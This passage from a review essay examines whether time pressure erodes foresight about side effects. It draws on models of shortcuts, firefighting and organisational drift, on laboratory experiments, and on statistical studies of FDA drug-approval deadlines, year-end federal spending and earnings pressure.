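With *C* at 4 and *Q₁* at 2, this threshold is 50%. If 40% of deadlines are unrealistic, the developer loses 2.4 by being honest and 2 by taking a shortcut, so the developer takes the shortcut. If 60% are unrealistic, the developer loses only 1.6 by being honest. Austin concluded that managers can eliminate shortcuts by setting deadlines so aggressively that missing one carries little stigma. He advised them to plan with separate, realistic estimates of when the work would finish.

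The tight deadlines help only because managers allow developers to miss them. A company that refused to move its launch date would get no benefit. Above the threshold, honesty also depends on each developer trusting the other to be honest. If one always takes shortcuts and so always looks punctual, the other suffers the full career penalty for admitting a delay and does better by taking shortcuts too.

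Basten, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of time pressure on software quality*, tested the model in two experiments with German software students. They set the penalties so that the threshold was 50%. In the first experiment, 48 students chose between honesty and shortcuts for money over 48 rounds. In the second, 124 students wrote simple web pages over 11 rounds. The last column below is the number of shortcuts divided by the number of tasks.

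| Experiment | Chance of an unrealistic deadline | Shortcuts per unrealistic deadline | Shortcuts per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 40% | 75% | 30% |
| Choices only | 60% | 42% | 25% |
| Choices only | 75% | 44% | 33% |
| Choices only | 90% | 21% | 19% |
| Web pages | 40% | 58% | 26% |
| Web pages | 50% | 45% | 24% |
| Web pages | 70% | 37% | 27% |
| Web pages | 90% | 40% | 36% |

Students became more honest about each unrealistic deadline as such deadlines became more common. In the first experiment, nearly everyone in the 90% group chose honestly in the second half. But shortcuts never disappeared at the predicted threshold, and in the second experiment unrealistic deadlines increased faster than honesty, so shortcuts rose from 26% of tasks to 36%. Basten and colleagues conclude that, under the conditions they studied, time pressure helps quality. The totals from their more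 realistic experiment suggest the opposite, because users are affected by how many shortcuts a product contains, however often developers resisted taking them.

Shape of Code's *A prisoner's dilemma when agreeing to a management schedule* (2019) objects that the analysis seems to have no practical use, because nobody can estimate the penalties or the probability of an unrealistic deadline. The formula still gives a useful warning about side effects, even if exact values may be unavailable. The developers in Austin's model know what damage a shortcut may do, but a team that skips a review for side effects usually has no specific harm in mind, so the perceived penalty *Q₁* is small. If *Q₁* falls from 2 to 0.2, the threshold rises from 50% to 95%. Very tight deadlines might therefore discourage shortcuts that engineers already feel guilty about but do almost nothing to prevent harms they have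 not imagined.

### Late repairs and the tipping point

A team that skips early checks in one rush may have no time for them in the next. Repenning, Gonçalves and Black (2001), in *Past the Tipping Point*, studied this pattern, which they call firefighting, in American manufacturers. One company's "Project X" started late, so its developers rushed the early work and went straight to design. Prototypes then revealed serious flaws. Developers worked almost without a break for months, and the product launched on time, which pleased the company. But the company had taken engineers from other projects without changing those projects' schedules.

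The formal model appears in Repenning (2001), in *Understanding Fire Fighting in New Product Development*. A company launches one product a year and spends two years on each, so at any time it has one product in early development and another in design and testing. The model rests on three assumptions:

- early work, such as finding out what customers need, reduces mistakes in the design phase;
- when engineers are scarce, the product closest to launch gets them first;
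- launch dates are fixed.

The first assumption is that *d* = *u* + *v*(1 − *f*), where *d* is the share of design tasks that go wrong this year and *f* is the share of early work that the company completed on the same product last year. Early work cannot prevent the share *u*, but it can prevent up to *v*. With invented values of 10% for *u* and 40% for *v*, a product that received all its early work has mistakes in 10% of its design tasks, and one that received none has mistakes in 50%. Engineers who might have been doing early work on next year's product must repair these mistakes instead. Next year's product then gets less early work, so more of its design tasks go wrong.

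Whether the company recovers depends on how much of its early work it completes this year. In the simulation, a company that completes 60% this year completes about 75% next year and almost all of it the year after. If it completes only 40% this year, it completes about 25% next year and eventually none. The tipping point, at which the company would complete the same share every year, is between 40% and 60%.

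A temporary overload can push a healthy company past the tipping point. In *Past the Tipping Point*, Repenning and colleagues raised a simulated company's workload for one year, then returned it to normal. The company recovered from a 20% increase but never from a 25% one. The busier a company normally is, the smaller the overload it can absorb, so a company that uses all its engineers' time has no spare capacity for unexpected work. Their model covers a series of products. *Why Good Projects Go Bad* (Taylor, Ford and Johnson, 2005) extends the idea to a single project, where repairs can overwhelm progress.

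Managers find it hard to learn from this because the benefits of firefighting appear before the harm. Moving engineers to a troubled project helps within weeks, while the damage to the next product takes a year or more to appear and has many possible causes. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) describes a similar "grace period" in factories, where skipping maintenance raises output until the machines start to fail. Managers then see engineers neglecting early work and blame them for being undisciplined. They may also promote the people who rescue late projects, which gives everyone else less reason to prevent problems.

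The field evidence for this model is unusually detailed. Researchers spent more than 15 months at one company, following three years of product launches and interviewing every development team that finished a product. They had already built case studies at four companies, and one project manager told them that "the only thing they shoot you for is missing product launch". But they designed the model to explain what they had seen, so its resemblance to these companies does not independently test it. The 20% and 25% figures come from the simulation's settings and are not a rule for real teams.

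For a team building a self-optimising system, early work would include identifying what the score leaves out and building ways to measure it. The model gives good reason to expect the team to skip this work in a busy year. It describes what happens afterwards less well, because it assumes that defects show up in testing and somebody has to repair them. An unmeasured side effect creates no repair work, so the team may fix its visible bugs, return to a comfortable schedule and still not know that it skipped anything important.

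### Drift towards an unseen boundary

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997) argued that organisations can lose their safeguards without a crisis or an obvious rush. In his model, an organisation moves within three boundaries. It goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, its workload becomes unbearable if it crosses the second, and its work becomes unsafe if it crosses the third. Rules leave people many ways to do a job, and they keep trying small variations, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules. Management pushes these variations towards lower cost, and staff prefer less effort. Both pressures move the organisation away from the first two boundaries and, over time, towards the third.

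People notice when costs or workloads become intolerable, but they may get no signal as they approach the limit of safety. Hazardous operations usually have several layers of protection, so weakening one layer has no visible effect. The remaining margin also depends on what other departments have done to the other layers. Rasmussen's example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Equipment added at the shipyard, overloaded trucks and excess passengers had all reduced the ship's stability. Separately, a transfer to a different port had changed the docking procedure, and operations managers were pressing for speed. Each decision looked reasonable to the people who made it, but none of them could see the combined effect.

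The review example shows how gradual such a drift could be. If a team cut two hours from its review at each release, the review would shrink from 40 hours to 10 over 15 releases. The first cut would raise the chance of missing a given side effect by only 1.4 percentage points, and the last by 5.8. If side effects take months to appear, the team could make many of these cuts before it had any evidence against them.

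Rasmussen expected some common remedies to disappoint. If an organisation widens its safety margin, people adapt and use up the extra room. Safety campaigns counter the drift only while they last. He thought it more promising to make the boundary visible and let people practise working near it.

Unlike the other models, Rasmussen's originally had no equations. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* turns it into a simulation, which reproduces the drift he described. This shows that the pressures he named are enough to produce drift, but not that real organisations usually drift. Rasmussen relied on reports of disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl, so Perrow's complaint about studying only failures applies to him too. The model is also hard to refute, because a defender can say that any organisation that does not drift has safety efforts strong enough to prevent it.

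A ferry's safe operating limits stay roughly fixed while working practices change. A self-optimising system can move closer to causing harm by itself, even if the team reviews it as carefully as before. Repeatedly measuring the system's distance from a fixed boundary would then be more useful than showing the team where that boundary is.

### Data that would tell the models apart

Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues (2017), in *Reviewing Literature on Time Pressure in Software Engineering and Related Professions*, suggest searching software records for fewer test runs under time pressure, and for fewer comments and more new bugs near deadlines. These data would be the easiest to collect, but they would do little to show which model is right, because any of them could explain a drop in checking near a deadline.

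Records from the months after a rush would be more informative. If Repenning is right, teams should recover from small overloads but not from slightly larger ones. His model would also expect most companies, over several years, to end up doing either nearly all of their early work or hardly any. Rasmussen's model predicts a slow decline that continues between rushes. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the amount of review depends on current rewards, regardless of what happened last year.

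A company could test the effect of rewards by dropping launch bonuses for some teams without changing their schedules. If the bonuses were drawing attention away from review, those teams should review more. If the teams are stuck in firefighting, they will still have no time for more review.

To test Austin's model, researchers would need to know what share of each team's deadlines are unrealistic and how many shortcuts developers take per task. If the model is right, the number of shortcuts should rise as unrealistic deadlines become more common, then fall sharply. Because developers hide their shortcuts, an outsider would have to inspect a sample of the work. Confidential interviews could also help, since developers in Austin's model know what they skipped, whereas people in Rasmussen's model think they are working normally.

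None of this would show the shape of the curve in the review example, because a team's records list only the side effects that somebody eventually found. Researchers could measure the curve by planting known side effects in a test system and randomly assigning teams 10, 20 or 40 hours to look for them. If the share that teams miss keeps falling with more hours, longer schedules should help, but if it levels off early, the teams lack something other than time.

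## Laboratory experiments on foresight and time pressure

People can miss the later effects of their decisions even when they have hours to think. The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner studied this with computer simulations in which volunteers ran an imaginary place and had to deal with the results of their decisions. In one, they directed the development of Tanaland, a country in Africa. In another, each was mayor of Lohhausen, a small town in central Europe. Dörner and Funke (2017) write in *Complex Problem Solving* that Lohhausen had more than 2,000 variables and that participants governed it for ten simulated years in ten hours.

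### Repairing whatever looks worst

Participants in Lohhausen began with a long list of problems, some important, such as youth unemployment, and some not, such as a swimming pool that needed new tiles. They could ask about anything in the town and had to think up their own measures, with no menu of options.

Dörner (1983), in *Denken und Handeln in Unbestimmtheit und Komplexität*, compared the most successful participants with the least successful. The least successful worked like a repair service, taking up whichever problem was most conspicuous and dropping it as soon as another looked worse, or they got lost in details. Successful participants changed direction less from one session to the next and backed each main decision with several supporting ones. Both groups asked similar questions at first, but the successful participants later asked fewer and more detailed ones.

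Dörner's explanation gives deadlines a large part. He supposed that a person's intentions compete for attention, and that the one with the most "selection pressure" wins. Before its deadline *T*, an intention of importance *w* has this much pressure at time *t*:

*w* / (1 + e^(*a*(*T* − *t*)))

The larger *a* is, the more suddenly the pressure rises as the deadline approaches. If *a* is 0.5 per day, a task of importance 10 due in ten days has a pressure of 0.07, while a task of importance 2 due tomorrow has a pressure of 0.76, so the less important task is done first. A task with no deadline has no pressure. A search for side effects seldom has its own deadline, so this theory predicts that engineers will keep putting it off, however important they think it is. Dörner programmed a computer with the full theory and found that its behaviour looked human, but he left open whether it could predict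 what a real person would do.

According to Dörner and Funke, people who feel helpless plan less, choose the first action that looks usable and stop revising their beliefs. They also become more willing to take risks and break rules. Dörner and Funke call this the emergency reaction and attribute it to the pressure of complexity, so a generous schedule might not prevent it.

### Waiting until there is a fire

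*Human error in complex problem solving and dynamic decision making* (Dörner and Güss, 2022) describes 24 errors that people made in three later simulations. The participants were 75 German and Austrian managers, who worked in groups, and 649 students, who worked alone. In a simulation called Moro, the player is an aid worker with 20 simulated years to improve the lives of a semi-nomadic tribe in the Sahel. Too many wells lower the groundwater and too many cattle destroy the grazing land, but both disasters develop slowly. One team considered creating more pasture, found that the present herd had enough, and dropped the idea without asking how large the herd would become.

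In a simulation of forest fires, participants commonly left their fire engines where they were because nothing was burning yet, even though they had seen in a practice round that the engines were slow and fires spread quickly. A recommender team would make a similar mistake if it waited for a complaint before measuring users' well-being.

The fire simulation lasts about 15 minutes and puts the player under time pressure. One participant sent an engine to ground that had already burned, although new fires were starting nearby. Dörner and Güss suggest that time pressure may have made people look at the screen less closely. But they also saw the opposite problem in Moro, where some groups with three hours to play put off every decision for the first 90 minutes while they collected information.

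Dörner and Güss watched people before anyone knew the outcome, so hindsight bias is less of a problem than in accident investigations. But they do not report how often each error occurred, and the causes they give are their own interpretations.

The comparison between good and bad mayors is also weak because jumping between problems may be a result of failure as well as a cause. A mayor whose town is falling apart has more conspicuous problems to jump between. Funke (1995), in *Experimental Research on Complex Problem Solving*, points out that each decision in a simulation changes what participants face next, so they follow their own paths through it. He also notes that the Lohhausen study contained a proper experiment, which people often overlook because its results were unimpressive. Two groups received different kinds of training and a third received none. The trained participants thought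 the training had helped, but they ran the town no better than the untrained group.

A later training study had a similar result. In *A study on the training of complex problem solving competence*, Kretzschmar and Süß gave students up to seven hours of practice on five simulations and tested them on a sixth. The study had 110 participants, including the control group. Practice made students better at working out how the new system behaved but, according to Dörner and Funke, not at controlling it. A team could therefore understand its recommender system quite well and still manage its side effects badly.

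### Acting before the results arrive

The American management scholar John Sterman used simpler simulations to study how the delay between an action and its result contributes to bad control. In *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (1989), participants managed investment in a simulated economy where new capacity takes time to build and building it adds to demand. After a single rise in demand, they typically ordered far too much capacity and then had to cut back sharply.

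Sterman's other experiment of that year used the Beer Distribution Game. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a brewery, and each orders from the next. Customers buy four cases a week for the first few weeks, then eight a week for the rest. Orders take several weeks to arrive. Teams' costs were about ten times what a simple ordering rule could have achieved, mainly because players gave too little weight to beer they had ordered but not yet received. For example, a retailer who is ten cases short and orders ten extra every week until the first delivery arrives four weeks later will have ordered 40 extra cases. Afterwards, many players blamed large swings in customer demand, although demand had changed only once.

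A team that adjusts its feed every week has the same difficulty. If a change takes three months to affect users' habits, the team will make about a dozen more changes before it sees the result of the first. It may then attribute the result to the wrong change, or to the users.

Some people cope with delays better than others. In *Learning in Dynamic Simulation Games*, Bakken (1989) compared players' results with their written reports. Contrary to some earlier research, players who understood the game better also performed better. The successful players were also more likely to express concern about future states of the system. This correlation does not show that telling a team to think about the future would help.

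Players in these games eventually see the damage, because the game tracks the cost of surplus beer and unfilled orders. The experiments therefore probably understate how hard it is to manage side effects that nobody tracks.

### Near misses that reassure

A near miss is an event that could have ended in harm but did not, partly by luck. It can give a team early evidence of a hazard if people read it that way. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked people to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated near-miss managers similarly to successful ones, and rated both significantly higher than managers whose missions failed. The participants included NASA employees and contractors as well as students, so people who worked in spaceflight also judged managers by the outcome.

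Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change what people do. Participants planned the daily operations of a simulated Mars rover, with estimates of how likely its wheels were to be damaged. Everyone saw the same failure data, but one group also read a paragraph describing a near miss. That group chose the riskier option more often.

Some relief after a near miss is reasonable. Suppose an engineer thinks the chance of failure is equally likely to be 10% or 30%, an average of 20%. One safe outcome should lower that average to just under 19%. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether such updating could explain their results, and concluded that near misses made people feel safer without necessarily making them think failure was less probable. An engineer who felt this way could write down the right risk estimate and then act as if the risk were lower.

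Expertise doesn't seem to stop people from taking more risks after a near miss. Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) describes an experiment with members of the public and specialists in risk analysis and natural disasters. In both groups, people who had experienced a near miss bought less insurance than people who had not, and some bought none. They were also less willing to evacuate before a possible hurricane.

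A near miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they see it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. They found this pattern in decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling, among people with different amounts of expertise.

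Evidence from real hurricanes is less clear. Dillon's *Close encounters* cites research on South Carolina in 1996, when Hurricane Bertha missed the state and Hurricane Fran later approached. The researchers found no sign that the false alarm had made people ignore the next warning. People facing a real storm have more at stake than participants in an experiment, and they may remember the first storm in ways that a short written description does not reproduce.

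These experiments fit Vaughan's account of how NASA came to accept damaged seals. They suggest that the normalisation of deviance can begin without a deadline or a large organisation, since individuals reading a short scenario also found a lucky escape reassuring. For a machine-learning team, a near miss might be a harmful ranking change that an engineer happened to notice the day before launch. Colleagues could describe it as proof that their checks work or as a failure that nearly reached millions of users. The 2012 results suggest that the second description would lead to more caution, though this helps only with harms that somebody notices.

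### Looking at less

The best-known argument that a shortage of time harms foresight comes from the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the psychologist Eldar Shafir. They say that people who lack something, such as money or time, concentrate on the shortage and neglect other matters. They call this effect tunnelling. Kuutila and colleagues give the example of hurried engineers who choose the quickest solution regardless of how it will affect the software later. Scarcity should also have a benefit, since the same engineers would stop polishing features that nobody needs.

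Attempts to repeat experiments on scarcity have produced both clear successes and clear failures. Many of those experiments concern money or small games, so even the successes are only indirect evidence about engineers with a deadline.

Experiments on software work test the idea more directly. In one described by Kuutila and colleagues, researchers tracked the eye movements of students choosing which software to buy. Students under time pressure looked at fewer points on the screen and spent less time on each. They also paid more attention to general topics and less to details. But two measures of the kinds of information they looked at showed no clear difference, so the pressure did not clearly make them ignore whole categories. The students who searched best were under time pressure and also had to justify their choice in writing.

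In a different experiment, programmers had a second task alongside their programming. Those with a time limit failed at the second task more often. Looking for side effects may well be the second task for a team whose job is to raise a score.

### Finding more per hour and less in total

Mika Mäntylä, who co-wrote the review, had earlier run two experiments on checking software. In 2014, he and his colleagues had students review a requirements document for defects and write test cases, with a reward for finishing quickly. In a manual-testing experiment with 130 students, he and a co-author set a time limit instead. The table lists both alongside an experiment in which participants wrote database queries. The *p*-values come from the review and give the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if time pressure had no effect, so a smaller value is stronger evidence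 of an effect.

| Task | Work done per unit of time under pressure | Quality under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing requirements | More defects found (*p* = 0.002) | No clear change in defects found (*p* = 0.342) |
| Writing test cases | Higher score (*p* < 0.001) | No clear change in score (*p* = 0.922) |
| Manual testing | More defects found (*p* < 0.001) | Fewer defects found (*p* < 0.001) |
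| Simple database queries | No clear change (*p* = 0.51) | Fewer correct queries (*p* < 0.001) |
| Complex database queries | No clear change (*p* = 0.82) | No clear change (*p* = 0.13) |

The 2014 result is the best evidence here that moderate pressure can speed up checking with little loss of quality. Some loss is still possible, because students under pressure found fewer defects in the requirements and the data were insufficient to tell whether this was due to chance. The manual-testing experiment, which limited people's time outright, showed a clear loss.

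Cutting review time can raise productivity while lowering quality. In the earlier example of a team reviewing a ranking system, the team finds 86% of side effects in 40 hours, or about 2.2% per hour, and 39% in ten hours, or about 3.9% per hour. The shorter review is over 80% more productive because the team finds the most in the first hours, but it misses more than four times as many side effects. A manager who measured side effects found per hour would conclude that the cut had been a success.

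Most of the wider evidence is consistent with this. Kuutila and colleagues compared the experiments and company studies that measured actual outcomes and tested them statistically. Nine papers found that time pressure made work more efficient, although in two of them too much pressure reversed the gain. Two other papers found that time pressure made work less efficient. Nine papers found that quality fell under time pressure, and three found that it rose.

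These counts overstate how clear the evidence on quality is. Kuutila and colleagues recorded the direction of every result, even where the difference could easily have been chance, because several weak results in the same direction can add up to good evidence. The nine papers that found lower quality therefore include Mäntylä's requirements review, with its *p*-value of 0.342. The evidence for the opposite effect is weaker still. Two of the three papers had *p*-values above 0.9, and the third reported a simple correlation that did not allow for other differences between projects. On balance, the evidence favours some loss of quality, which Kuutila and colleagues suspect happens because people spend less time on the work. This evidence does not show how large the loss would be in a given team.

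### Defects that nobody has listed

In a requirements review, participants look for errors in a document, and researchers can score them against a list of known defects. There is no such list for side effects. Someone has to imagine that a feed could make its users lonelier before anyone can check whether it does. If time pressure does not impair defect detection in an experiment, that result may therefore be weak evidence of how it affects people's ability to imagine side effects.

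There is some evidence that time pressure does more damage when people must work out a method for themselves. Kuutila and colleagues summarise a case study in which a telecommunications company blamed time pressure for 70% of defects in algorithms, but only 17% of defects where a required function was missing or wrong. Imagining a harm seems closer to designing an algorithm than to checking a list of functions. However, the company assigned these causes afterwards and may have blamed deadlines too readily.

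Extra reviewers help more with known kinds of problems than with unimagined ones. Mäntylä and his co-author calculated from the manual-testing experiment that several rushed testers could together find 71% more defects than one unhurried tester for the same total effort. For example, if five rushed testers work independently and each has a 30% chance of finding a given defect, the chance that at least one finds it is 83%. But if a side effect would not occur to any of the five, adding more people like them does not help. Engineers with the same training and the same dashboard are quite likely to overlook the same side effects.

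Working in a group does not guarantee wider attention either. One team that Dörner and Güss watched ran a simulated chocolate company in Vienna. Its members discussed the market leader but never noticed that a cheaper rival had overtaken it, even though the charts on their screen showed this. Dörner and Güss think the team may have avoided a problem it was afraid it could not solve.

Students may also react to pressure differently from professionals. Kuutila and colleagues cite research in which time pressure improved the performance of professional accountants but worsened that of accounting students. In a software experiment, however, pressure improved the performance of less knowledgeable participants by 16% and that of more knowledgeable ones by 6%. The effect of expertise probably depends on the task, so it is hard to say whether experienced engineers would do better or worse than the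 students in these studies.

In one experiment in the review, participants under time pressure were more willing to report bad news and felt more personally responsible for doing so. In another, participants under high time pressure were less willing to continue a troubled software project. If these results hold in companies, a deadline could make engineers less likely to notice a side effect but more likely to report one they have noticed. They would still need enough contact with colleagues to report it, though, and a study of real software testing found that testers and developers communicated less under pressure.

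Laboratory pressure also ends with the session, whereas pressure at work can last for months. Kuutila and colleagues describe an internet start-up that researchers observed for 19 months, during which its managers deliberately created a sense of emergency. Quick decisions helped the company grow at first, and growth seemed to require even quicker ones. The board eventually ignored valid objections because deciding fast had become more important than deciding well, and the company went bankrupt.

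## Statistical studies of deadlines and later harm

Researchers who study real decisions usually cannot assign time pressure at random. Teams often rush because a project has already gone wrong, so a company might find more defects in its rushed projects even if the haste did no damage.

A deadline set by outsiders can help to separate the effect of haste from the effect of difficulty. If a law allows twelve months for every project, the deadline does not depend on how hard each project is. But hard projects are more likely to be unfinished when the deadline approaches. Suppose 1% of the easy products an agency approves later prove harmful, compared with 5% of the hard ones, and haste affects neither rate. If staff finish the easy products in month five and the hard ones in month twelve, products approved at the deadline will be five times as likely to prove harmful as the rest.

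Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing products of similar difficulty, or by looking at the same point in the review process before the deadline existed. They can also look for deadlines unrelated to when a project began.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limit for reviewing new drugs until 1992, when Congress let it charge drug companies fees and, in return, imposed deadlines. The limit was twelve months for standard drugs, later cut to ten, and six months for priority drugs. The agency had to meet the deadline for nine drugs in ten and could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees if it failed.

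In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. The near-deadline drugs had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8) and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a severe safety warning (1.2 to 20.5).

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. A confidence interval gives the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. Both intervals lie above 1, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but they leave the size of the difference very uncertain. If 2% of other drugs are withdrawn, odds 5.5 times as high would mean that about 10% of drugs approved near a deadline are withdrawn. At the ends of the interval, that share would be 2.6% or 36%. A regulator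 might accept 2.6% for the sake of faster approvals, but probably not 36%.

Because few drugs are withdrawn, the intervals are wide and the results are sensitive to small errors in the data. For example, if 5 of 100 near-deadline drugs are withdrawn and 2 of 200 others are, the odds ratio is 5.2. If one of the five withdrawn drugs has the wrong approval date and belongs in the other group, the ratio falls to 2.8.

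### The dispute over the data

FDA officials objected to the data in the same year, and Carpenter and his co-authors stood by their finding. Carpenter then returned to the question with a different team and data from a longer period. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) began by showing that the deadlines changed the timing of the agency's decisions. A priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. There was no such peak before the deadlines. When the limit for standard drugs fell from twelve months to ten, the peak moved from the twelfth month to the tenth.

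They then examined 337 drugs, adjusting for the disease each treated, its novelty and the company's experience. Near-deadline drugs had 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal and 3.3 times the odds of a severe new warning. Confidence intervals calculated from the standard errors are roughly 1.5 to 32 and 1.2 to 8.7, so the larger study did not make the effect on withdrawals much more certain. It also found more safety alerts for these drugs, but no clear difference in how often companies discontinued a dosage.

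Carpenter and colleagues tried to rule out the explanation that drugs approved near a deadline were simply harder cases. They compared these drugs with similar ones approved at other times, and with drugs approved at the same stage of review before the deadlines existed, and reported that the results agreed. But matching can only account for differences that researchers can observe, and drugs from different decades differ in other ways besides their deadlines.

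On the FDA side, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 data contained several clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious confounding variables (other factors that could produce the same pattern). After correcting the data and adding such variables, they found that the relationship was neither robust nor statistically significant. FDA staff have an interest in defending the agency's decisions, but they also know its records well, and the example above shows how much a few corrections could matter.

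Later studies disagree too. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported on an FDA analysis of more than 200 drugs, of which 11 were withdrawn for safety reasons and 30 received severe warnings. How close a drug's approval came to the deadline did not predict either outcome, but with only 11 withdrawals, a study could easily miss a real effect. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) describes a study led by Nicholas Downing that counted 123 safety events among 222 drugs. Drugs approved near the deadline had significantly more of these events. Most were warnings and safety communications, and only three were withdrawals, so the study provides little evidence about withdrawals, the most serious outcome.

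Downing's team also found fewer safety events among drugs the FDA reviewed in under 200 days, according to Pharmacy Times' *Drug Safety Concerns Often Noted After Receiving FDA Approval*. This doesn't fit the idea that faster reviews are worse. Straightforward drugs probably get through review quickly, while reviewers still working near a deadline may have both a harder drug to assess and less time left.

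If the deadlines did cause harm, they most likely did so at the end of the review. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff worried about a rush to finish drug labels, which tell doctors about dangers and unsafe combinations. Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs under the deadline system were less likely to go before an advisory committee of outside experts. Near-deadline drugs also seemed less likely than other drugs to go before a committee, but this difference was statistically significant in only one of two models. For a machine-learning team, the equivalent would be launching without the outside review that might have revealed an unfamiliar harm.

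The FDA studies make it plausible that deadlines cause harm, but they do not establish it. The evidence that deadlines change the timing of decisions is much stronger than the evidence that they make decisions worse.

### December and other informal deadlines

Calendar dates offer a cleaner comparison because they do not affect a drug's safety. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that regulators in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea approved 18.6% of their drugs in December, more than twice the average for other months. Approvals also rose at the end of each month and before national holidays. They rose in the week before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and in the week before Lunar New Year only in Asia.

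Cohen and colleagues think this pattern arises because regulators want to finish pending work before a natural break. Regulators approved especially many drugs in December in years when they had approved few earlier. A formal target does not explain the pattern. The FDA's reporting year ends in September, so a quota should produce a peak in that month.

Drugs approved before these informal deadlines later had significantly more reports of harm, including hospitalisations and deaths. The difference remained when the researchers compared drugs approved for the same disease in the same year. December drugs were no more novel than others, which counts against the idea that regulators save difficult cases for the end of the year. Companies also did not seem to be aiming for a lenient December review, since applications did not surge in February or June, when they would have had to apply to get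 one.

The December approvals are better evidence for an effect of haste than the comparison around formal deadlines, though regulators still choose which waiting drugs to approve that month. The measure of harm is weaker, because doctors and patients fail to report many harms and drugs that more people take attract more reports. Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but they could not measure the lives saved by drugs that reached patients sooner. If regulators are normally too cautious, some of the rushed approvals may have done more good than harm.

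Engineering teams set themselves similar deadlines, such as finishing a feature before the end of a quarter. The December results suggest that haste could cause problems at a company even if no manager had ordered anyone to hurry.

### Money that expires in September

American federal agencies usually lose any money they have not committed by 30 September, when the budget year ends. Liebman and Mahoney (2013), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, analysed 14.6 million federal contracts from 2004 to 2009 and found that spending in the last week of the budget year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year. A former procurement officer on the West Coast told them that he got a call at 9 p.m. every 30 September, when the year had just ended on the East Coast, asking whether he could spend any money in his remaining three hours.

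They tested whether the rush affected quality by looking at 686 large information technology projects, worth $130 billion in total. Each project had a score from 0 to 10 that combined its cost, punctuality and an assessment by the agency's chief information officer. Spending on projects that began in the last week had 2.2 to 5.6 times the odds of a lower score, depending on which other factors the analysis controlled for.

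A few large failures account for much of the gap. When the researchers weighted projects by cost, 48.7% of last-week spending went to projects scoring below 4, compared with 8.6% of other spending. When they counted every project equally, 10.6% of last-week projects scored below 4, compared with 5.7% of the others. The equal count is probably the better guide to how often a rushed purchase goes wrong, and the weighted figures to how much money is involved.

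The whole result came from the officers' assessments, since last-week projects did no worse on cost or punctuality. Those two measures may miss problems, because agencies could reset a missed target and then appear to be on time. But an officer who remembered the September rush might have marked a project down because of it. Liebman and Mahoney therefore checked whether the gap was larger when the officer had been at the agency for more than three years, and found that it was similar. They also compared projects from the same purchasing office, in case the least competent offices were the ones that left their buying until September. The gap was about the same, although they could identify the office for only 41% of the projects.

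It is harder to tell whether haste caused the lower scores. Agencies facing an expiring budget have less time for each contract, but they also buy things they otherwise would not have. Competitive contracts in the last week of the budget year were somewhat more likely to attract only one bidder, which suggests that staff were short of time. Liebman and Mahoney could not determine how much of the drop in quality came from lack of time and how much from worse projects. This is the study's main weakness as evidence about time pressure, because a bad project can fail even when the team has plenty of time.

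The Department of Justice had a way to avoid the rush because it may carry unspent money over to later years for information technology, though generally not for other purchases. The table shows the share of spending that fell in the last week.

| | Information technology | Everything else | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | 3.4% | 9.3% | −5.9 points |
| Other agencies | 12.1% | 8.5% | +3.6 points |

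The estimated effect of being allowed to carry money over is 9.5 points, the gap between −5.9 and +3.6. This is good evidence that removing the deadline removes the rush. The evidence on quality is much weaker, because only one of the department's 15 projects in the data began in the last week. That project had the highest score of the 15, but one project is not enough to show that the policy improved quality, however small the *p*-value.

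A later analysis did not find the drop in quality. *Year-End Federal Spending and Government Waste* (Fichtner and Albanese, 2018), written for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, examined 208 technology projects from 2014 to 2017. Officers gave the 57 projects that began in the last month of the budget year an average rating of 4.11 out of 5, slightly better than the 3.90 for the others. Cost and schedule overruns were almost unrelated to the time of year.

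Fichtner and Albanese used the last month instead of the last week, so their sample mixes rushed projects with better-planned ones. They calculated simple correlations without allowing for the agency or the type of project. They also warned that the ratings were unreliable, because government auditors had found that officers understated the risk in 19 of 25 defence programmes. But Liebman and Mahoney had found moderately lower quality when they used the whole last month, so the choice of period doesn't fully explain the disagreement. Their result may hold only for the years they studied, or depend on a few very large projects.

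### Companies that just meet their forecasts

Stock market analysts forecast companies' earnings, and investors can punish a company for falling short by a penny. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) asked whether trying to avoid a shortfall leads to more workplace injuries. They identified companies that had met or just beaten a forecast, since their managers had probably strained to do so. The data covered 868 companies and 35,350 yearly records from individual workplaces, according to MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017).

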